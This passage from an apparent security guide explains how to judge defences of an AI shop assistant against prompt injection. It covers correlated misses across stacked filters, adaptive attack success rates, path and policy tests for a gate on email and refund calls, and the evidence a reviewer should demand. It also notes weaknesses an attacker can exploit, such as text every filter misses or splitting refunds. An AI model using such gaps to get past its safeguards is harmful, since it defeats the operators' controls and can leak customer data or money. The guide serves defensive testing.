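Suppose the shop puts three filters in a row, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar attacks. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks when tested alone, and their misses are independent, 1 attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But if the second filter misses half of the 100 attacks that get past the first, and the third misses half of those that remain, 25 get through. If all three miss exactly the same attacks, the second and third filters add nothing.

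An attacker can search for text that every filter misses. Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, and their attacks still succeeded.

Layers that examine different things may share fewer weaknesses. Some of Anthropic's products check incoming text for injections and separately check whether outgoing tool calls are dangerous. Anthropic says an attack must defeat both checks "independently", meaning that it has to pass each one, but the checks' misses may still be statistically correlated.

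The shop can measure the overlap by testing each later layer on the attacks that got past the earlier ones. Published figures sometimes allow a rough estimate. VentureBeat reports that single attempts at adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time without safeguards and 2.09% with them. The safeguards therefore let through about 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

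### Testing a deterministic gate

Repeating the same forbidden call 300 times reveals little about a deterministic gate, because the gate returns the same result every time. If one input in 10,000 gets past the gate, an attacker who finds that input can use it repeatedly, so the 0.01% failure rate understates the risk.

A tester therefore has to establish that every path to the sink passes through the gate, and that the gate's policy is right. To check the paths, the tester can replace the model with a script that requests forbidden calls. For the shop's rule that a customer's email goes only to the address on the account, the tests would include:

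| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Try to send mail from every other program, including scheduled jobs and retries | The mail service refuses, because only the gate has its credential |
| Request a forbidden email in every mode, attended and unattended | The gate blocks it each time |
| Stop the gate and request a permitted email | No email leaves |
| Change the recipient after the gate has approved the call | The program rejects the changed call |
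| Remove the recipient check from a test copy and run the tests again | At least one test fails |

The last test checks the tests themselves. If they all pass without the recipient check, they never depended on it.

Giving the mail credential only to the gate is stronger than searching the code for calls to the mail service, because it also covers programs added later. It doesn't cover other ways to send the same data, such as a web request, which the map lists as a separate sink.

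To check the policy, someone who understands the rule but didn't write the gate should work out in advance which requests should pass. Under the shop's refund rule, a refund of exactly £50 should pass, and one of £50.01 should fail without a manager's approval. An approval for one order shouldn't allow a payment on another.

A harder case is two refunds of £30 on the same order. The gate could treat them as two small refunds or as one of £60, and its code can correctly enforce either. The shop has to decide which it meant, because if the gate treats each refund separately, a customer could collect £300 in ten refunds without breaking the rule in the code.

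The tests also need to include calls that the gate should allow, to catch faulty rules like the one in the airline's baggage gate. A program can then generate thousands of varied calls, including some with unusual characters or missing fields and some sent simultaneously, and check that none produces the forbidden effect.

These tests don't cover what the email says. For that, the shop still needs repeated attack tests and the percentages that come with them.

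### Evidence to ask for before accepting a security claim

A reviewer who hears that an application is secure should ask for:

- **The map and the forbidden effects**, with the control that prevents each one. If the only control is an instruction or the model's training, the reviewer should treat the effect as possible.
- **Raw counts from the attack tests**, including the number of scenarios, attempts per scenario and distinct techniques. "0%" could mean none of 20 or none of 20,000.
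- **The test conditions:** the exact model version, the tools it could use, the safeguards in place, what the testers knew, how long they had and who paid them.
- **The definition of success**, with a few complete traces of attacks that worked and attacks that failed.
- **Results on ordinary tasks**, both with and without an attack, compared with the same application without the defence.
- **For each gate**, a list of the paths to its sink, the results of the path and policy tests, and the name of the person who approved the policy.
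- **For each detector**, its false-alarm rate on the application's own traffic, where violations may be rare.
- **The latest replay of past violations**, with a date later than the most recent change.
- **Known failures and accepted risks**, such as the shop's decision to treat pasted text as the customer's own.

A model's system card supports only part of such a claim. Gray Swan's agents didn't have the shop's mail tool, database or memory, so a 2.0% success rate in those tests isn't the rate at the support desk. The card can help the shop choose a model, but the shop still has to test its own application.

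The evidence may support a narrower claim than the supplier made. If the supplier can provide only the gate tests, the reviewer can accept that a receipt can't redirect the customer's email, while still treating the email's contents as untested.
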